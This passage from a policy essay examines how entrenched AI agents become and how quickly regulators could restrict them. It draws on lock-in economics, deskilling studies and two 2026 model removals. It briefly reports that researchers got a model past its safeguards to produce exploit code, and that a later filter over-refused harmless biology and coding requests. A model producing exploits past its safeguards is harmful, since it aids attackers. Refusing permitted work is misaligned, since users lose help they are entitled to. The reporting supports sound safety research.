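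An agent becomes harder to remove when other software depends on its output. For example, an online shop's warehouse system might use an agent to decide what to do with each returned parcel, and its accounting system might pay refunds based on those decisions. Without the agent, parcels would pile up and refunds would stop, perhaps in departments that didn't know they relied on it. The dependence can also extend beyond the firm. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece from August 2026, points out that business AI relies on layers of models, cloud platforms and software suppliers, and that a failure in one layer can spread to the others.

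Suppliers want to keep the revenue they earn from agents, and managers who built their departments around agents want to keep their budgets. The sums are large enough to be worth defending. Companies in the 2026 survey spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models, up from $4.5 million two years earlier, and expected to spend $11.6 million the following year.

| What has changed | Effect on vendor exit | Effect on agent exit |
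|---|---|---|
| Workflows | Small, if the new agent can fill the same role | Large: the firm must rebuild a process |
| Prompts, tools and memory | Large: the firm must adapt and retest them | Small, unless vital knowledge exists only in the agent's memory |
| Staff | Small | Large and slow: the firm must hire and train |
| Security approvals | Moderate: the new product needs its own | Small, if staff still have access to the systems |
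| Contracts | Fees or notice owed to the old supplier | The same, plus promises to customers that people can't keep |
| Other software | Small, if the new agent accepts the same requests | Large: something else must answer every request |
| Groups that gain | The old supplier objects, but its rivals help | Every supplier has a reason to object |

To stop using AI agents, a firm needs people and routines it may no longer have, whereas leaving a vendor mostly requires technical work, which the firm can speed up by spending more.

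### Arthur's model of lock-in

Firms also influence one another's choices. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), models how this can lock a market into one technology. A better-known version followed in 1989. The model depends on *increasing returns*: a technology becomes more valuable to the next user as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the subject, gives the example of railway gauges, because a gauge is more useful to a railway if connecting railways also use it. An agent may likewise become more useful as it gains customers, because other software companies then have a reason to connect their products to it.

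In a simple version with made-up numbers, two suppliers, A and B, sell agents. Firms arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice. Before any firm has chosen, half of them value A's agent at 10 and B's at 7, and the other half value A's at 7 and B's at 10. Each firm that chooses a supplier adds 0.5 to the value of that supplier's agent for every later firm.

If *a* firms have chosen A and *b* firms have chosen B, a firm that naturally prefers B compares

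- A: 7 + 0.5*a*
- B: 10 + 0.5*b*

A firm that prefers supplier B will still choose A once A has at least seven more customers than B. Until one supplier has a lead of seven, every firm follows its own preference, so each new choice is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. On average, one supplier gets seven ahead after 49 firms have chosen. From then on, every new firm picks the leader, regardless of its own preference. Which supplier wins depends on the order in which the first firms arrived, and the winner may not have the better product.

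The model also shows why late control requires a larger tax. At the start, a tax of just over 3 on A would persuade the firms that prefer A to choose B. When A is 40 firms ahead, its larger customer base is worth an extra 20, so the tax would have to exceed 23. A tax of just over 3 would no longer change any firm's choice.

Arthur's result reverses if returns diminish. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as it spreads because developers use the best dam sites first. Two technologies of this kind share the market, and small incentives still work.

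The model only partly fits agents. Its firms choose once and never leave, so it explains why newcomers follow the leader but not how hard it is for an existing customer to quit. They also choose a single technology, whereas real companies often use several AI models. In Arthur's set-up, A and B compete to replace an outmoded technology that is wearing out, so firms can never go back to it. If A and B are suppliers of agents, the model describes vendor lock-in and rules out agent exit by assumption.

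The same arithmetic could apply inside one firm, where agents compete with people for tasks. Because Stripe's agents share their tools, moving one task to agents can make the next one cheaper to move. Each task still done by people may cost more as the team shrinks. Whether these effects lock the firm into using agents depends on how large they are.

### Several suppliers, one dependence

Firms that use several AI suppliers can still be locked in, because a model that one team is trying out is not ready to take over another model's work. In a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of companies used three or more families of AI models "in testing or production", up from 68% less than a year before. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) charts these figures as the share of enterprises "running" three or more families, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

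The survey also covered only 100 executives, and the survey company did not choose them at random. All of them worked at companies that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and were already deploying AI. Andreessen Horowitz, which published the results, is an investor in OpenAI.

A firm that uses several models may still have no backup for any of them. According to the 2025 survey, companies buy from several suppliers mainly because different models are good at different things, although some also want to avoid lock-in. A firm that uses one model for coding, another for customer support and a third for search depends on all three, and has a backup for one only if it has tried another in the same job. Both surveys also report that switching costs are rising.

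Standard interfaces make it easier to leave a vendor. If a firm's tools use the Model Context Protocol, a new supplier's agent can connect to them without the firm rebuilding each one. But a standard helps only with the parts it covers, as Messer illustrates with databases. SQL, the usual language for querying a database, is a public standard. Oracle added its own language, PL/SQL, and customers spent decades writing business rules in it, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting those rules. A firm could face the same problem with agents if its tools followed an open standard but its agents' memory and permissions stayed in one supplier's format.

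Making it easier to switch suppliers may also make it harder to stop using agents. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks that agents could do. If switching suppliers would take six months, its managers might hand over only 20 of them, for fear of being left without a working supplier. If a second supplier could take over within a week, they might hand over 60. The firm would then be better protected against the failure of one supplier, but a restriction on all agents of that kind would leave it with three times as many tasks to return to people. In the 2026 survey, companies were using more model families and spending more, which is consistent with this, but they could also have been spending more because the models had improved.

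AI may also make leaving easier. *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* (Sobrado, 2026) argues that AI now does the tedious work of moving from one software supplier to another. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about consumers, whose agents can work across many online services and so make it easier to switch between them. The same abilities could help a firm replace its agents. A coding agent could adapt prompts and connections for a new supplier. For routine tasks, it could write ordinary software to replace itself, which would be a form of agent exit.

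There is little direct evidence of how often AI helps customers leave. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the economics of software, notes that the closest earlier studies did not directly measure whether customers cancelled subscriptions after building a replacement. It also cites SaaSBench, a test in which AI still struggled to set up and connect business systems with many parts. Replacing a deeply embedded agent involves this kind of work. However, coding agents are improving quickly, so the result may soon be out of date.

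### Do people lose the skills they would need?

People can take work back only if they can still do it. Some of the best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot growths during the procedure. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

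The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

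| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final results differed significantly from its initial results. But three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

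The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the lost skill may return once the AI is gone. For a firm that uses agents, the Polish result is closer to a temporary outage, and the Norwegian result is closer to permanent removal. If skill does return, the firm's exit time includes the time this takes.

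Studies of programmers have mostly examined whether people learn skills when working with AI, rather than whether they forget them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports a randomised trial by Anthropic of 52 mostly junior engineers using an unfamiliar programming library. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those who had an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those who coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an agent's work. The four participants who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so their approach may not explain this difference.

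In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what happens when people give up agents. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with a coding agent or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did better on the first task but understood their own code much less. They also did slightly better at adding features, but only because they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for performance on the first task, the agent users did worse. A firm that gave up coding agents might similarly be left with good software that its engineers don't understand well.

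The students recognised the problem but still liked the agent. Even those who had used only the chatbot rated their preference for future tasks at 3.9 out of 5 for an agent and 2.7 for the chatbot. Employees with similar preferences would probably resist if their firm tried to remove its agents.

When people lose access to AI, their performance may drop partly because they put in less effort. In a reading experiment with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had just lost access to AI skipped more problems and solved fewer of the remaining ones, 76% on average compared with 89% for people who had never had it. This effect could wear off as people get used to working without AI again.

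The evidence over longer periods is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt, because the data did not show who used AI. On an open practice site, programmers with stronger signs improved a little more slowly, losing about 6% of the average gain in ratings. Yao found no significant link among those who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI.

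Yao also summarises two workplace studies that provide evidence against a general loss of skill. When an AI assistant in a call centre broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group on a later task without AI, while junior lawyers showed no average gain.

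Most of these tools assisted people who were still doing the work. A doctor with an AI that spots polyps still performs every colonoscopy, but a clerk whose agent handles all refunds might not process one for a year. Agents could therefore erode skill more than these studies suggest, although that is an extrapolation. The results are more worrying for beginners than for experienced staff, who seem better able to keep their skills or recover them. Managers could therefore be right to believe that their staff can take over from the agents, but only until the experienced staff retire.

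### Measuring depth instead of counting users

The second premise therefore holds only where a firm has also lost a working alternative, and user counts don't measure that loss.

The *share of agent-run tasks with no tested fallback* is more informative than the number of people using agents. A fallback counts as tested if people or ordinary software have recently done the task at its normal volume with acceptable results. If 5,000 people at one company use agents for 40 tasks, and 36 of those tasks have a tested fallback, the company's share is 10%. If 50 people at a second company use agents for 40 tasks, and 10 have a tested fallback, its share is 75%. Judged by headcount, the first company would seem far more dependent, but the second would have much more trouble removing its agents.

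This measure counts a task such as summarising meetings as equal to paying wages, unless someone weights the tasks by what would happen if they stopped. It can also hide a shared fallback. If the same 20 employees are the backup for ten tasks that each need 15 people, every task would pass a test on its own, but the employees could cover only one of them if all ten agents stopped at once. A restriction on a whole class of agents would cause this, so firms need to test some fallbacks together.

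Other measures can detect particular kinds of dependence:

| Measure | Kind of exit | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore acceptable service in a drill without agents | Agent | Whether the firm could meet a regulator's deadline |
| Share of the team that has done the task unaided in the past six months | Agent | Loss of practice |
| Number of other systems that send requests to the agent | Mainly agent | Dependence in other departments |
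| Share of agents that pass the firm's own tests on a second supplier's model | Vendor | Whether a second supplier is a real backup |
| Share of the agents' memory that the firm can export and reuse | Vendor | Knowledge that would stay with the old supplier |

TechRadar's article recommends that organisations assess how they would keep operating if access to a critical system changed overnight. Official business surveys could ask firms the same question about AI agents, but a firm that has never tried working without agents can only guess. The surveys should therefore also ask when the firm last tried working without them, and for how long.

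## What removing AI models cost in two cases from 2026

The third premise of the case against waiting is that entrenchment makes restriction costly and slow. In 2026 the US government twice forced people to stop using AI models. The Pentagon had relied on Anthropic's Claude for classified work since 2024 and took about seven months to remove it. In June, Anthropic switched off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launching them. Customers seem to have lost little in the 19 days before Fable 5 came back.

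The model with the longer history was much harder to remove, which roughly fits the premise. But the two cases differ in several other ways that could also explain this.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Claude was the first advanced AI model to handle classified work for the US government, according to a BBC report cited in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Military staff used it to sort satellite images and drone footage, help identify potential targets and do research. In July 2025, Anthropic announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Adoption was strong, and staff widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write software, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times.

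Other companies had built on Claude too. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes intelligence for armed forces and helps them select targets, contained many prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. These are mostly the kinds of ties that make it hard to leave a vendor.

The Pentagon also had no replacement ready. A senior official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (mid-February 2026) that competing models were "just behind" in specialised government uses, which would complicate an abrupt switch. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, but the Pentagon was not yet using their models for classified work.

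The removal order arose from a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk. 吳 dates the designation to 27 February, and Reuters dates it to 3 March. The Pentagon and its contractors had six months to phase out Anthropic's products. An internal government memo gave the limit as 180 days, which would have ended on 26 August if counted from 27 February.

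### Why staff delayed

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, but the magazine expected the hardest work to be reworking everything that people had built around Claude. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven.

The new systems would then need approval for military networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. At that pace, certification begun in March 2026 would have ended between March and September 2027. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months.

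Many staff did not want to switch. Some delayed because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. Developers complained that changing suppliers would mean losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In some cases, people went back to doing data searches by hand in Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had done for them. One official called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

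Others delayed because they didn't expect the order to last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and withdrawing in a way that would let them return if the Pentagon reinstated Claude.

Only some of these reasons for resisting are evidence of entrenchment. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that xAI's Grok often answered the same query inconsistently, but someone who had started using Claude the day before could have made the same complaint. The developers' loss of their agents is better evidence, because a new user would have had no agents to lose. Betting on a settlement reflects doubt about the government's resolve more than dependence on the product.

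Capital Brief reported that, within days of the order, ten defence start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Most of J2's companies were involved in large defence contracts, so they had a strong reason to obey. The report does not show how long the replacements took.

### Late, but faster than the forecast

The Pentagon itself started slowly. In mid-March, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to begin the transition from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. Almost three months later, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its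 classified systems.

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, estimated that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He expected to finish by the end of the month. 吳 reports that Pentagon officials confirmed in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, though several people told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until the beginning of that month, including in operations against Iran.

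If use ended in the first ten days of October, the removal took 31 or 32 weeks, five or six weeks longer than the 180 days allowed. The Pentagon could miss the deadline without a penalty because it had set the deadline itself.

The accounts of Maven conflict. Michael said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources, as 吳 relays them, said that Claude was deeply integrated into the military's main intelligence and data systems, a description that closely fits Maven. They also said that people were still using Claude there almost to the end.

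Neither side is neutral. Michael was publicly defending the policy, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) lists him among the officials who had attacked Anthropic and its executives. Some of the BBC's sources may have opposed the move, as many of Reuters' sources did. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had made another model the standard choice while some users or workflows still relied on Claude, or if the BBC's sources meant a different system.

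The timing of Maven's move off Claude matters because Maven was one of the places where Claude was most deeply embedded. If Maven moved months before the other systems, a capable contractor can overcome deep integration fairly quickly, and something else delayed the others. If Claude stayed in Maven until October, Maven would be some of the best evidence that entrenchment slows removal.

Either way, the Pentagon finished almost five months before the earliest date that Saunders' forecast implied. The comparison is a little unfair, because Saunders was talking about certifying a new system to replace an old one. The department may have put new models into systems that were already approved, which could be quicker. It also approves its own systems and can speed up the process when its leaders want to. A hospital that needed an outside regulator to approve a replacement could not do that.

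No published figure covers the whole cost of the removal, which would include rebuilding workflows, certifying the new systems and any work that staff did more slowly or not at all in the meantime. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models substantial and expected a loss of productivity, but estimated neither. The two large sums in the coverage are contract values. The $200 million was the maximum value of Anthropic's contract, and the $1 billion or more that Reuters mentions is the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts with national security agencies.

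There may also have been gains. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both. The IT contractor had said almost the opposite about Grok in March. The models had changed in the meantime, which might explain some of the difference, but neither opinion is based on a published test.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

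Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

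The restriction therefore affected many people whom the order did not cover. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research and advisory firm Forrester, suggests that Anthropic could have avoided a complete suspension if it had been able to prove that it and its customers were excluding foreign nationals. Forrester adds that proving this would be very difficult, especially where other companies host or resell the model. The disruption caused by a restriction can depend as much on how precisely the supplier can apply it as on how heavily users rely on the model.

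The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

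Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The evidence on what customers lost is thin, and much of it comes from firms that advise them. Forrester thought a substantial impact on businesses unlikely because most had not yet meaningfully built the models into their products and services. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* likewise called the immediate impact limited, since Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Both firms made these judgements while the models were still offline, and neither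 based them on a survey of customers' losses. But both sell advice about this kind of risk, so they had little reason to understate the damage.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its leading general model until that week. Gartner mentioned an automatic fallback to Anthropic's older models but advised clients not to depend on it. It told them to choose a replacement for each task and to pause any task for which lower quality or different behaviour would be unacceptable. Gartner warned that work needing the most capable model might "fail back" to people. There is no count of firms that had to return work to people.

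Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number of people who could have used Fable 5, since far fewer are likely to have tried it in three days. Even so, the episode supports the distinction between adoption and entrenchment, because a model can reach a huge number of people within days, long before many of them depend on it.

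Some of the disruption came after the models returned. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding. A firm that had tested its agents on the June version would have had good reason to test them again.

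Anthropic also took on obligations in return for the lifting of the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce, so a cautious customer might have hesitated before relying on Fable 5 again.

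### Why the comparison cannot isolate entrenchment

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Since 2024 | Three days |
| Fallback | No rival in classified use in February; some work done by hand | Anthropic's other models, immediately |
| Notice | About six months | None |
| Scope | All Anthropic products, for the Pentagon and its contractors' military work | Two models, for all customers |
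| Exit time | About 90% moved in six and a half months; use ended after about seven | Access ended the same day; time to restore customers' work unknown |
| Reported costs | Rebuilt software, recertification, lost agents and lost productivity; no total | Little disruption expected; stricter filters afterwards; no total |

Time in use is the table's closest measure of entrenchment, but the two cases also differ in almost every other way. If the Pentagon had started using Claude only three days before the order, it would have had no workflows to rebuild. It might still have waited months for a replacement, because no rival model was in classified use, even though Claude would not have been entrenched.

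If customers had used Fable 5 for two years before the government acted, and Opus 4.8 had still been available, some could probably have moved their work to Opus 4.8 after a few weeks of testing. Others might have come to depend on Fable 5 for tasks that Opus 4.8 could not do. The June suspension does not show how many firms would have been in each group.

A notice period can also make a removal take longer than it needs to. When people have six months to finish a job that needs two, some will leave it until the fourth month, particularly if they hope the order will be reversed. The Pentagon's removal took seven months under a six-month deadline, but it might have needed much less time. Fable 5's customers had no notice, but many could postpone a task until the model came back. Waiting 19 days does not show that a firm could manage without the model permanently.

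The Pentagon was also using Claude in military operations when the order came. Commanders may be reluctant to change a tool during a conflict, even if the change would be technically simple. Most businesses would not face that problem, although a retailer might be similarly reluctant to replace an agent in December.

### What the cases leave untested

Neither order was a response to usage data. The Pentagon acted over the terms of a contract, and the Commerce Department acted after researchers demonstrated a hazard. Nobody had chosen an indicator in advance and set the level that would trigger a restriction, so the cases show what can happen once a restriction begins, but not whether a trigger based on usage data would fire in time.

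The two cases show that the response lag can vary widely depending on who has to carry out the order. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers that it or its partners controlled, so it could withdraw the model from every customer within hours. At the Pentagon, staff and contractors had to remove Claude from one system after another. A regulator who acts through the supplier can shorten the lag to almost nothing, but not the users' exit time. If Anthropic had cut off Claude at the Pentagon on the day of the order, the department would still have needed months to approve and install a replacement, and would have been without Claude in the meantime.

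Both orders also left other AI models available. The Pentagon case mainly tests how hard it is to leave one vendor, and the Fable 5 suspension did not require even that, because customers could switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. When Michael said that 90% of the work had moved, he meant to other companies' models. If a regulator had banned every model of that kind, the department would have had to return the work to people or ordinary software, and its progress in replacing Claude would not have helped.

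Military use of Claude may not have depended much on agents. Scientific American says that the Pentagon was not using Claude to carry out complex, multistep tasks autonomously. Reuters' sources mentioned agents that developers had built to search data, but these may have been exceptions or done fairly narrow jobs. Replacing agents that work through many steps would probably have taken longer.

There is little evidence of what removing AI agents would involve. The staff who returned to Excel are one example, but Reuters does not say how many tasks this affected or how much longer they took. Vincent also interviewed an official about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Using Claude at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where it was impossible to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's estimate,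 and it compares two sets of tools rather than the same office before and after a ban.

### How far the Pentagon case supports the premise

The Pentagon case supports the claim that removing an embedded model is slow. The Pentagon missed a six-month deadline despite a direct order from its leadership, several willing suppliers and a very large budget. It kept using a product it had officially declared a security risk, even in combat operations. If the risk had been a dangerous fault in the model, the people it threatened would have remained exposed for most of that time.

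It also shows that a restriction can be possible despite resistance and deep integration, even where officials and contractors predicted a painful transition. The delay was seven months, which a regulator might accept for a harm that builds up gradually but which would be far too long for a fault that could cause a disaster on any day. The claim about cost is harder to judge because the evidence consists of complaints and predictions, and the officials who know how much the department spent have not published a total.

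Evidence that would separate entrenchment from the other causes may already exist. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic's products. The contractors were all under the same order and could choose from the same rival suppliers. The department could compare each contractor's reported reliance with the date it finished removing Claude to see whether deeper integration took longer to undo. It would need to compare systems with similar security requirements, since the most deeply integrated systems may also have been the most sensitive and the slowest to gain approval.

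## How early a trigger must fire

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. Adoption across a whole industry could keep rising during a delay that long, so a trigger has to fire before adoption reaches the level where a restriction would be too disruptive to impose. The faster adoption grows and the longer the response takes, the lower the level of adoption at which the trigger must fire.

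### The timing rule

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as potential users run out. The simplest curve with this shape is the *logistic curve*. If *a* is the share of firms that use agents, the odds of adoption are *a*/(1 − *a*), which is the number of firms that use agents for each firm that doesn't. At a share of 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds are easier to project than the share because, on a logistic curve, they grow by the same factor every month, while growth in the share speeds up and then slows down.

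Suppose a restriction is affordable only while the share of firms using agents is no higher than *A*. Let *L* be the total delay, which is the reporting delay (the age of the data when the regulator reads them) plus the response lag. If the odds double every *D* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during the delay. The trigger must therefore sit where

odds at the trigger = [*A*/(1 − *A*)] ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*)

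If *A* is 30%, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the odds double every six months and the total delay is 12 months, they double twice, so the trigger must be set at a quarter of those odds, or about 0.107. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the share, 0.107/1.107, or 9.7%. If three of the 12 months were reporting delay, adoption would already be about 13% when the regulator read the 9.7% figure, and it would reach 30% nine months later, just as the restriction began.

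| Odds double every | Total delay | Trigger level, if *A* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 9.7% |
| 6 months | 18 months | 5.1% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.6% |
| 3 months | 18 months | 0.7% |

These figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured the share at which restricting agents becomes unaffordable, and 30% is only a convenient number.

Growth rates are uncertain too. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% one year to 40% the next. The odds rose by a factor of 1.8, equivalent to doubling about every 14 months. But the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled in roughly half a year. At McKinsey's rate, a 12-month delay would put the trigger at 19%, about twice the level in the first row of the table.

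Overestimating growth does less damage than underestimating it. Suppose a regulator expects the odds of a firm using agents to double every six months and sets the trigger at 9.7% of firms. If the odds actually double every 12 months, the restriction begins when 18% of firms use agents, which is earlier than necessary. If they double every three months, it begins when 63% do, more than twice the highest acceptable share.

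The formula also assumes that every firm will eventually use agents. If adoption levelled off at 60% of firms, the first trigger could be set at 12% instead of 9.7%, so this assumption makes the rule slightly cautious. A more serious problem is that firms may react to the trigger. If they expect the restriction to exempt existing users, they have a reason to adopt agents before it takes effect, and adoption will grow faster than the regulator projected. If they expect no exemption, some will delay adoption.

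### Where the delay comes from

The reporting delay alone can take up much of the available time. DSIT's figures on agents, for example, came out nine months after its last interviews. An annual survey can add as much as another year, because adoption might pass the trigger just after the interviews end.

The response lag depends on whether anyone already has the power to act. Three bills before the US Congress at the start of December 2026 would each create that power by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, to be the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third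 parties.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is time, since most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress had passed it on 4 December 2026, the day their article appeared, those measures would have begun in June 2028. Over 18 months, the odds of adoption would grow eightfold if they doubled every six months and 64-fold if they doubled every three.

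If Congress waited for a survey as slow as DSIT's before passing such a law, *L* would be 27 months, even with a vote on the day the results came out. With six-month doubling, the trigger would have to be set at about 1.9%, not far above the 1% of UK businesses that DSIT found using agents in 2025. With three-month doubling, it would have to be set below 0.1%, or about three firms in DSIT's sample of 3,500. A sample of that size would be too small to show reliably whether adoption had reached that level.

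But most of the 18 months is the time needed to set up the regulator and give it powers. Once that was done, responding to later triggers would take only as long as the regulator needed to reach a decision and give firms notice. Congress could therefore remove much of the delay by passing the law that sets up the regulator before any trigger fires, even if the law restricted nothing at first. Such a law would cost firms very little, and it would allow a restriction to wait until adoption was higher.

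The SAFE AI Act has one much faster power, emergency halting orders, which would be available almost immediately. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes this as a targeted authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". That could cover an agent that attackers had learned to turn against its users. The authority would be hard to apply to a gradual loss of skill or to an industry slowly losing its fallbacks, because the danger would never be immediate.

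Another of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Risks that evaluators can find in testing would then need no usage trigger, because the check comes before anyone has adopted the model. Approval is less effective against failures that arise only when many organisations' agents interact, since evaluators would have to predict them from much smaller tests.

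*L* should also include the notice given to users. If firms need seven months to leave, as the Pentagon did, a rule must give them about seven months' notice to avoid interrupting their work.

A regulator can set a later trigger if its first measure stops growth quickly, even if the full restriction takes longer, because the timing rule counts only the delay until growth stops. Suppose the data are three months old and the regulator can freeze new deployments of agents within another month. With six-month doubling, the trigger for the freeze could be set at 21% instead of 9.7%. In this staged response, the regulator would start with the freeze, which is easily lifted, and could spend the following months deciding what existing users should do. However, existing users could still hand more of their work to agents during the freeze, so agents could become harder to remove even if the number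 of users stopped growing.

### Counting dependence instead of users

The timing rule uses the share of people who use agents to estimate how disruptive it would be to restrict agents. Adoption is a poor variable for this, partly because much of the disruption would come from tasks that nobody else is ready to do.

If two industries had each given 30% of their tasks to agents, an adoption trigger would treat them the same, even if one had tested fallbacks for most of those tasks and the other for very few. The trigger would probably fire too early for the first industry or too late for the second.

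A trigger based on the share of tasks with no tested fallback would also allow more harmless use. A firm might start using agents in January and keep the staff who used to do the work until December. Its use of agents would rise at once, but removing them would remain fairly easy for most of the year. The firm could also lower its share while keeping all its agents, by testing whether people could still do the tasks.

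The drawback is that dependence can rise suddenly. When a company closes the department that used to handle its claims, dozens of tasks may lose their fallback on the same day. Several large firms might also close such departments at about the same time, for example after a new model proved much better at the work. A logistic curve describes many small, separate decisions and would not predict these jumps, so a regulator who used dependence in the timing rule would need a wider safety margin than the formula gives.

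AI companies have begun to measure something closer to dependence in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies allocate computing power. The share of research done by AI is more informative than the number of employees who use Claude, but it would not show whether researchers could resume doing that work themselves.

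### A trigger that fires on a forecast

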